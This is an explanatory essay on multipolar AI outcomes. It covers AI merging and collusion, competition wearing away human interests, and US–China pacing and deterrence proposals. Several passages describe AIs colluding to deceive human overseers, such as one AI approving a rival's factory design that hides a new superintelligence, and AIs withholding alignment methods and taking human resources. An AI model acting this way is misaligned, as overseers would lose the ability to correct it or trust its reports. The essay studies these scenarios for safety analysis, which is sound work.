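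The original AIs would only need to check that the new AI had the agreed goal, which they could do while building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, every pair of AIs could gain by merging, and any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by adopting a common goal, if a trusted third party enforced the change. Dai notes that this process might stop when only two groups were left, since there would be no third party to enforce it.

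Averaging the two AIs' goals is less simple than it sounds. Suppose a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 30,000 staples. A successor that gave equal weight to each paperclip and each staple would make only staples. If it gave a paperclip more than 30 times the weight of a staple, it would make only paperclips. The two AIs would probably do better to divide the steel between the products. They would still have to agree on the shares, and there is no generally accepted way to decide what a fair bargain is or to distinguish hard bargaining from extortion. Dai's proposal helps more with enforcing a deal than with reaching one.

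If AIs did reach such an agreement, a world that began with many of them could end with a singleton without a war, and without any AI ever having a decisive strategic advantage. People who wanted many AIs in order to avoid a single ruler would get one anyway, with goals none of them had chosen. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it matters much that the takeover story in their book has only one superintelligent AI. They explain in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on If Anyone Builds It, that they expect one AI to pull ahead, but that a story with a group of AIs would end much the same way and be harder to write.

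A merger might also undo a popular plan for protecting people. Robin Hanson hoped that people could live comfortably in retirement if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws they used with people.

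Foresight Institute suggests that giving everything a single goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. If so, AIs might prefer to stay separate. But McCluskey points out that a single goal doesn't require central planning. A company can give its employees shares so that they all want profit, and let them decide how to earn it. A merged AI could similarly contain many parts that try competing strategies.

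Indifferent AIs could harm people without merging, so doubts about merging are not enough to show that people would be safe. The AIs might agree only to leave one another's property alone, while treating human property as free to take. They might not need any agreement. An AI that discovered a weapon that could kill all the people but none of its rivals might use it if it expected no retaliation. The rivals would have a reason to object only if they wanted people alive or expected to lose something from their deaths.

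### Why people couldn't join the deal

People would presumably want a share in any agreement among AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on If Anyone Builds It, that people couldn't take part on the same terms as the AIs. AIs might inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see that they were trustworthy. Two AIs might jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted. A person invited to join such a project couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell which of the AIs' proposals were deceptive. If people did know how to verify that an AI would serve them, they could have built an aligned AI in the first place.

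The gap in understanding could defeat even a simple system of checks. Suppose the AI that wants staples designs a new kind of factory, and people ask the AI that wants paperclips to check that the design is safe. The design contains a hidden program for a new superintelligence that will divide the world between staples and paperclips. The paperclip AI sees this and approves the design, while people see only a factory and a favorable report. The two AIs don't need to communicate separately, because the paperclip AI can find the offer in the design.

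Efforts to make an AI safe might also keep it out of agreements with other AIs. Many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change them. Dai argues that a corrigible AI probably couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or that was corrigible by different people. If merging brought large advantages, corrigible AIs would fall behind incorrigible ones.

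### Whether AIs could check one another

All of these agreements rely on AIs verifying something about each other, and there is little evidence so far that they could do this at the necessary scale. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Current models would probably do better. But these strategies were short programs in an ordinary programming language, whereas a modern AI's behavior comes from an enormous array of numbers, its neural weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also contrast readable code with opaque neural weights.

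The more an AI could lose by trusting the wrong program, the more accurate its checking has to be. In the game above, suppose the other program is either a genuine conditional cooperator that will detect any treachery, or a fake that will defect. Cooperating is then the better choice if the chance that the program is genuine is more than one in three. But if trusting a fake meant losing 50 points, as it might if betrayal led to destruction, the chance would have to be above 96 percent. AIs might therefore collude over small matters, such as keeping quiet about each other's mistakes, long before they would trust each other with a plan to take over the world.

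McCluskey doubts that negotiations would go as smoothly as the theory suggests. An AI's values may not take the form of an explicit function that another AI could read and average with its own. AIs may also be unsure whether a rival is running the code it displays or using the data it claims to use, and a rival able to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof.

Dai's plan avoids some of this, since the parties inspect only the new AI. But they would then have to build an AI that reliably has a chosen goal, which is the alignment problem that people have not solved. An AI that couldn't solve it either would take a serious risk by handing everything to a successor. The merging argument therefore applies to AIs that are better at alignment research than people. Such AIs may well exist at some point in an intelligence explosion. People would want their help with alignment too, but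 the AIs might keep the best methods to themselves.

AIs with only partial knowledge of each other could still collude to some extent. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that don't see each other's code and have only a belief about which program they face, as an AI might if it knew only that another AI came from the same company. In their simulations, programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. Developers might therefore reduce collusion by limiting what AIs know about one another, but this would conflict with Foresight's hope that AIs would read one another's code to keep agreements that benefit everyone.

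### Whether a deal would last

An intelligence explosion would be a bad time to make a lasting agreement, because the parties' strength could change quickly. Suppose two equal AIs agree to divide everything in half, and a year later one is ten times stronger than the other. The stronger AI could then get more by breaking the agreement. If both had foreseen this, they might have agreed on a different split, but each might have expected to be the one that grew faster.

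Binding code helps only if the commitment survives every later change an AI makes to itself. A joint successor is more promising, because the original AIs give up the power they would need to break the deal. They could each hand over one percent of their resources at a time and stop as soon as the other did, so a cheat would gain at most about one percent. This wouldn't work for something the AIs couldn't divide, such as the only factory for an essential chip, and an AI might keep a hidden copy of itself as insurance. These look like problems very capable AIs could often solve, but they give AIs more reason to hesitate than the simplest version of the argument assumes.

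### Whether people would have anything to offer

AIs might want to include people if people were useful to them or dangerous to leave out. *The case for AI property rights*, by the writer Guive, argues that taking property by force is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next once it becomes normal. AIs that owned property would want to preserve the legal system. In a related proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that under present law people and AIs would each do best to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even if doing so badly harmed both. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that benefited both.

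Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could take from humans without making other AIs fear that they would be next. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he steals from other people. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring human property, and they might be able to inspect a partner's mind to check that it made the same distinction.

That answer is less convincing while AIs are improving rapidly. The strongest AI this year might be as helpless next year as people are now, so it has some reason to want a rule that protects the weak. It would have less use for the rule if it could get a share in a joint successor. Guive's argument is therefore strongest when AIs can't yet verify one another or merge, and so still need laws. People also have the most to offer then, because they control the power stations, chip factories and data centers.

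McCluskey thinks AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate closely enough to act as one, because evolution selected people heavily for the ability to model other people, and developers will probably put less emphasis on that skill in AIs. He expects AIs to reach that level of cooperation after an unpredictable delay, during which people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever shared goal the AIs adopt. He says this possibility is hard to analyze and leaves him quite nervous.

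He also considers people building an enormous number of AIs that each approximate human values with random mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the AIs would agree on roughly what people want. But he thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect the mistakes to be mostly unrelated.

McCluskey thinks the truth lies somewhere between Foresight's confidence in voluntary cooperation and Yudkowsky's expectation that the AIs will act as one, but he can't tell which is closer. He also doesn't share Foresight's view that people must prevent a single ruler no matter what. He would much rather live under an AI dictator that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, because any two people have an enormous number of goals in common. He thinks checks and balances among AIs would at best leave people in a precarious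 position, and it isn't clear to him what they would do with the extra time. He gives a 50 percent chance that Drexler's methods for preventing collusion would let people use superintelligent advice to find something more stable.

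## The case that competition among AIs wears away human interests

Competition could lead to a world indifferent to humans even if AIs never collude or merge. Suppose every AI obeys its owner and no developer pulls far ahead. Competition could still favor whoever spends the least on people, so that human interests count for a little less each year. This could happen even under a stable balance of power.

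In the essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander concluded that competition would gradually erode all human values unless someone installed a "Gardener" over the whole universe to protect them. This conclusion is awkward for people who want many AIs, because the competition they hope to preserve would cause the erosion.

### What grows fastest

Bostrom makes a version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. People enjoy art, play and friendship partly because these things helped their ancestors survive, or at least didn't hold them back much, and nothing guarantees that this will remain true. Bostrom imagines minds that, for efficiency, hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs, until a rich and technically brilliant civilization contains nobody who is conscious. He also imagines beings that never rest or play and so outproduce those that do. Evolution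 would still produce complex and intelligent things, but no longer ones that people care about.

To prevent this, someone would have to change which agents prosper, for example by taxing those that spend only on growth and subsidizing those that spend on worthwhile things. A country that did this alone would fall behind its neighbors. Bostrom therefore thinks that under certain conditions only a singleton could do it.

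A simple example shows how fast the pressure might work. Suppose two groups of AI-run companies start with equal wealth. The lean group puts all its income into expansion and grows by 10 percent a year. The generous group spends part of its income on human welfare and grows by 9 percent. After 100 years, the lean group's wealth has grown about 13,800-fold and the generous group's about 5,500-fold, so the generous group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 29 percent. The table also gives its share if generosity halves its growth.

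| Years | Generous group's share if it grows by 9% | Generous group's share if it grows by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

With the smaller cost, the decline is slow, and people who depend on the generous group become enormously richer. They would still lose out on things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose in step with total wealth, the generous group could afford only 57 percent as much land after a century as at the start. If an intelligence explosion let both groups grow as much in a month as they do here in a year, the same decline would take about eight years.

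The example assumes that the cost of caring for people rises in step with wealth, which may be wrong. The generous group might instead spend a fixed sum each year, equal to 1 percent of its starting wealth. Its wealth would then grow by 9 percent in the first year and by almost 10 percent a year later on, and its share would never fall below 47 percent. The cost of keeping eight billion people comfortable might be fixed like this, since their needs don't have to grow with the economy. If so, the dangerous period is early, when the cost is still large compared with what AIs own and a small lead may decide who controls the rest.

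### Whether good values can keep up

Agents that care about people might avoid even this disadvantage for a while. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates who does the work, whose values direct it, and what those values protect. When a parent hires a guard to watch over sleeping children, the guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it and the children are what those values protect. Carlsmith is sure that people will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, and thinks some writers haven't faced this. But human values could still compete if very capable AIs worked to advance them.

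Such AIs could copy whatever their rivals did. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants people to flourish both need resources first, so both could invest as much as possible and spend the proceeds on their different goals at the end. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can do this. If it holds, the generous group could keep its half by postponing its generosity. Competition would then favor patient agents, whatever they cared about.

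Living people can't postpone eating for a century, though, and Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal. They may have to protect frail human bodies that a rival could threaten. They may spend effort making sure their successors share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. A rival that never considers whether its strategy causes suffering could also move faster, even if it would have regretted the suffering on reflection.

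His most extreme case is a "locust," an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as it can. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would let an AI reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A locust would do it, but an AI that wanted paperclips wouldn't, because it would lose the material for making them.

Locusts are a different problem from the arms races and space races that Bostrom thinks a singleton could stop. Every side in such a race would gain from an agreement to slow down. No such agreement is possible with a locust, because it wants the waste. Other agents would have to stop it from arising or limit what it could do. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough.

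It is hard to say how much a few locusts would matter. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring them completely would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, and agreed that people would need serious countermeasures if attackers had the advantage in space. That guess depends on the physics of space warfare and on minds that nobody has built. For the next few decades, the more relevant possibility is that ordinary companies behave like locusts as a group, even though nobody who owns or runs them wants that.

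### The production web

Critch (2021) tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Competing firms sell software that can manage a company. Managers let it take over most of their work, and companies that automate less fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and similar industries trade more and more with one another, because they make deals faster than people can. With robots, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
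3. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their human workers and give them generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
4. Regulators lose track of how the companies operate. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
5. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

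Critch then changes the details. In one variation, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend money on and why. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, because the pressure to produce more and faster doesn't depend on who takes which step.

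Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. Similarly, aligning one company's AI or shutting one company down might change little. Critch wants developers to give AIs strong preferences against human extinction, but he also wants ways to reduce competitive pressure itself.

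A skeptic can object that the story seems to contain an ordinary alignment failure that it doesn't mention. Competition explains why companies invest so much, but not why they would never stop. An AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders would invest heavily to keep up with rivals, but it would eventually use the proceeds for the shareholders. If oxygen were running low, it would tell them and work as hard to secure air as it had to secure steel.

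One answer is that alignment comes in degrees. Meetings between an AI executive and its board take time, so a board that fears falling behind may tell the AI to stop checking in, even though every board would be happier if they all slowed down. Small departures from what the owners want could then accumulate. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of the owners' intentions and nobody corrected the errors, 37 percent would remain after 10,000 decisions and less than 1 percent after 50,000. But an AI that corrected its own mistakes, or asked about the few decisions that mattered most, would do far better.

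The skeptic seems mostly right about the last step of the story. Shareholders need to breathe, so AIs even roughly loyal to them would have a strong reason to protect the air, and could negotiate with one another to do so if antitrust law allowed it. People who own no shares have less reason to feel safe, because an AI can be perfectly loyal to its owners and give no weight to anyone else. Its owners might be able to buy clean air and water for themselves long after others couldn't.

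### Institutions that no longer need people

People without shares now rely on wages, customs and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these protections also depend on a need for human work and thought that AI could remove. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't need people.

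In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make coffee and houses because people want them and have wages to pay for them. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would lose most of those wages. Companies would then have less reason to make things for people and more reason to make things for other AI-run companies.

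Cultures have had a similar safeguard. Ideas can spread even when they harm their believers, but those that destroyed whole communities tended to disappear along with the communities. AIs could keep such an idea going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of how a pattern might spread through AIs. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later AIs. Models from other companies could then fall into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent this behavior, so people can still intervene. States might also need their citizens less if they could tax AI profits instead of wages.

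Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world because AIs can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could gradually become absolute, as in the growth example, where people became thousands of times richer but could afford less land.

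People might not notice the danger in time. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before AI has automated every task. A worker who judged the danger by wages would be reassured for most of that period. The paper therefore recommends that governments track other signs, such as how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

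Rich countries support many people who don't work, including children, retirees and people with severe disabilities, so institutions must have reasons to look after people besides needing their labor. However, workers pay for most of this support, and they have reason to want it because they have children and expect to grow old. It is much less clear who would insist on it if almost nobody worked.

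*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But if millions of people lost their wages quickly, they would buy less from the companies that pay for AI development, and they might vote to restrict data centers while their votes still counted. Other AI-run companies could replace the lost customers only after building an economy that didn't depend on human spending. The argument is therefore stronger for a slow decline with generous retirement packages than for a sudden one.

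Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely this outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely by automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The paper offers no figure of its own. Its argument that institutions serve people partly because they need people is much better supported than any forecast of how quickly that need will disappear.

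### Whether competition favors cooperation

Competition doesn't always produce ruthless and uniform competitors. Plankton compete fiercely for the same light and nutrients in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses. Human kindness also came from competition, because groups whose members helped one another tended to beat groups whose members didn't. Anger at cheats helped keep the cooperation going.

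AIs might be better than people at judging whom to trust, because they could read one another's code and remember for centuries who had broken a promise. If honesty and tolerance help any society to function, a society of AIs might reinvent them. On this view, Alexander's essay is too gloomy, because competition created much of what he fears it would destroy.

But people may no longer meet the conditions that made cooperation beneficial. Cooperation evolved mostly among individuals of similar strength who could help or punish one another. Evolution made people kind, but they have been much less kind to other animals than to one another. AIs could likewise be good to one another and still take what they wanted from people, as a farmer takes eggs from a hen. Companies already keep contracts and protect their reputations, but few people would think a world containing only companies was good.

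Valuing a friend also differs from calculating that friendship is useful. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out might not need such rules, and would then cooperate only while doing so served its goals, as Bostrom's AI that computes digits of pi would.

The argument from cooperation is more useful as advice about timing. If most of the early AIs cared about people, later AIs might have to respect human interests in order to trade with them or join their alliances. Liberal societies grew partly by letting people with different beliefs work together under shared rules. An AI society that began with such rules might keep them for a long time. But developers would first have to make enough aligned AIs, and competition alone wouldn't produce them.

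### What taxes and ownership rules could do

If competition puts those who care about people at a disadvantage, governments could try to reduce that disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI, limiting what AIs can own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more wealth a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may lose influence to countries that don't.

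The tax wouldn't have to be large. In the growth example, a yearly tax of about 0.9 percent of the lean group's wealth would cut its growth to 9 percent and stop the generous group's decline. If the generous group received the money, a tax of less than 0.5 percent would be enough at the start.

Getting every country to join the tax is harder. If a country with 5 percent of the world's wealth refuses the tax and grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else grows by 9 percent, its share reaches about 12 percent after 100 years and more than 80 percent after 500. So at ordinary rates of growth, an agreement with a few small holdouts could work for generations, which is better than we would expect if only a singleton could help. It would fail much sooner if companies moved to a holdout to avoid the tax, as they do in one version of Critch's story, or if AI made growth many times faster.

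Members of the agreement could respond with tariffs on the holdout's exports, which would not require a world government. However, tariffs work only on a country that needs to sell things to the members, and a production web that supplied its own energy, materials and machines might not need to. Like wages and strikes, tariffs depend on other people being needed, so they would work best early on.

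A law could stop AIs from owning property, but a human owner could comply with it and still have no real control by approving every AI recommendation without reading it. Governments could instead give every citizen shares in AI companies, which would provide an income that didn't depend on work and answer part of the worry about people without shares. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

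Taxes can also move the problem from companies to the state. People who lived on government payments would no longer depend on companies that didn't need them, but the state might not need them either. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Shares that people owned outright might be safer than yearly payments because a government would have to seize them openly, but a government with automated police could do that too.

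### When enforcement becomes a singleton

A treaty that only limits AI development can leave taxes and property to its members, but rules against competitive pressure have to change both. Bostrom lists taxation among the things a singleton controls. Protecting human interests from competition may therefore require an authority closer to a singleton than preventing an intelligence explosion alone would.

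How much closer this would bring the world to a singleton depends on Carlsmith's distinction between races and locusts. If every major power would prefer a slower race, each needs only good evidence that the others are complying, and an agreement that members are free to leave might last. A locust, or a government that wanted dominance more than prosperity, would have to be forced to comply. An international body that could collect its tax from the strongest state on Earth, and stop anyone from becoming strong enough to refuse later, would be a singleton in practice, even if it did nothing else and left schools, courts and police to 200 governments.

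Preventing locusts, AIs built only to expand, may be easier than containing them. A body that inspected new AIs and blocked locusts would need fewer powers than one that managed the whole world economy. But it would have to recognize a locust before its release, and it couldn't block a pattern like the production web, which can arise among AIs that each look harmless.

A singleton might also fail to solve the problem. It would have no competitors to stop it from being generous to people, but that wouldn't give it a reason to be generous. If AIs did its work and fighting, it would need people no more than the companies in Critch's story do. Alexander's Gardener protects human values only because Alexander assumes it has them. It's also uncertain whether anyone could create a singleton in time.

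For these reasons, some people would rather look for a set of institutions that could do the Gardener's job together. Countries have sometimes agreed to restrain profitable or militarily useful technologies, though never on this scale. Such institutions would also remove one of the main attractions of having many AIs, the chance to learn from early mistakes. Rules strong enough to hold back competition everywhere would be very hard to change, so people might have to get them right the first time, as they would with a single AI.

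## The case for agreements short of a singleton

Restraining competition everywhere would require control over taxes and property. But many people who fear an intelligence explosion think states and companies need to agree only on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and can stay independent in everything else. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes one detailed plan as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could take the time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

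Rivals have made such deals before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while disagreeing about almost everything else. But missiles are easier to count than improvements in AI. The proposals for AI differ mostly in how they would detect violations and make a state or company comply.

### Threatened sabotage

The simplest design needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

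1. If a state races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger.
2. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave the others at its mercy, such as a way to locate their nuclear submarines or a missile defense that nothing can penetrate.
3. So its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They can do this fairly easily, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil training and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers.
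5. Each state expects this response, so none of them makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable will require care. They want states to announce in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

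Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because a state that races to superintelligence may lose only some computers, not its cities. Suppose a state would gain 100 points by winning the race and lose 5 if it were sabotaged. Racing is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of sabotage is above about 95 percent. If the state would lose 1,000 points instead, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough to deter it. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed. A state that feared losing control of its own AI would value winning less and be easier to deter.

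Rivals also have to notice the project in time. An intelligence explosion driven by better software might look from the outside like a data center doing ordinary work. It has no obvious starting point either, because AI's share of the research at leading companies has grown gradually. States would have to choose a threshold and then work out whether a rival had crossed it.

### Off-switches in many hands

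A multi-sovereign version of deterrence tries to make stopping a project quicker and safer by preparing for it in advance. It would work like this:

1. A group of states founds an international organization and moves most frontier computing power into a few secure facilities under its control.
2. The organization and every member state monitor what runs there. They also track advanced chips elsewhere, which is feasible because so few companies can make them.
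3. The members set a limit on AI capabilities and adjust it over time.
4. If a developer crosses the limit, the organization cuts off its access to computers and models.
5. If the organization doesn't act, or is itself the offender, member states can act instead. They would start with shared off-switches and, in an extreme case, one state could intervene alone.

The last step is meant to prevent the organization from becoming a tyrant. At first, the organization would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, when it could make binding decisions about its members' coal and steel industries. Supporters hope that countries such as France and the United Kingdom could start the organization and press the leading AI powers to join. Getting those powers to join is the hardest part, since they would have to hand over control of the computers that give them their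 lead.

Giving many states an off-switch would also cause false alarms. If ten states could each halt development, and each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be 40 percent per year. Requiring two states to agree would reduce that to at most 9 percent, but a single state that correctly saw a danger could then not halt development on its own.

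### A wait between generations

Company leaders proposed less drastic measures in late 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

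In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Under its central rule, as summarized in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training, release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

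Even a short wait between generations could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because it would set a minimum time for each one. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take just under a year. With a three-month wait between generations, they would take about 39 months, and new generations could never arrive less than three months apart. The real delay would probably be smaller, because developers might make each generation a bigger jump and the previous model could keep doing research during the wait.

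Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless. If the dangerous period lasts for six more generations of Anthropic's models, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law.

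Zvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that its audits would be effective. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could satisfy any written requirement for a risk report without revealing much. He also wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That reason would not apply if those states paused too, but Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

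### A limit on capability

Another approach would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor the models.

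OpenAI favors perplexity as a measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the latest models, which have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Anyone choosing a limit faces a serious problem because, as Pachocki stresses, nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which figure.

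The limit could also be reached sooner than its authors expected. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one.

In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models:

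| Model | Log-perplexity | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game such a limit. It might also push them toward more reinforcement learning, he warned, where badly designed rewards can teach a model the wrong goals. He prefers to combine measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a wait before developers use a new model to build its successor.

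These proposals are still outlines. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify which safety milestone would let developers pass the limit or who would verify it. Amodei likewise leaves the capability thresholds to a government agency.

### A deal between the United States and China

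One country's laws don't bind its rivals. *AI 2040*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a deal called Plan A that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and verify what the other was doing, without creating a global regulator. Other countries with major AI programs or a role in making chips would eventually join. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. Verification might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

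Plan A is also meant to ensure that a state gains little by quitting. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side might hold kill switches for the other's new computers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could then destroy the other's computers without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory.

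*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a stricter draft treaty, which would limit the computing power developers can use for training and track chips to enforce the limit. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it argues that racing would be worse.

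People disagree about whether an international deal is necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives more reason for hope about acting alone, because Chinese developers progress faster by learning from American models and would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. This supports a modest slowdown, which would not be enough if Lifland is right that many years are necessary.

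### What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, no international treaty limited how fast or how far AI could improve itself. Amodei praises the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

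Companies have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions set the companies back in a close race, but nothing obliges either company to do the same again.

A hotline could still help states manage a crisis. If a training run went wrong, or one state thought another had sabotaged its computers, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not stop either state from automating its research.

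### A threshold that has to keep falling

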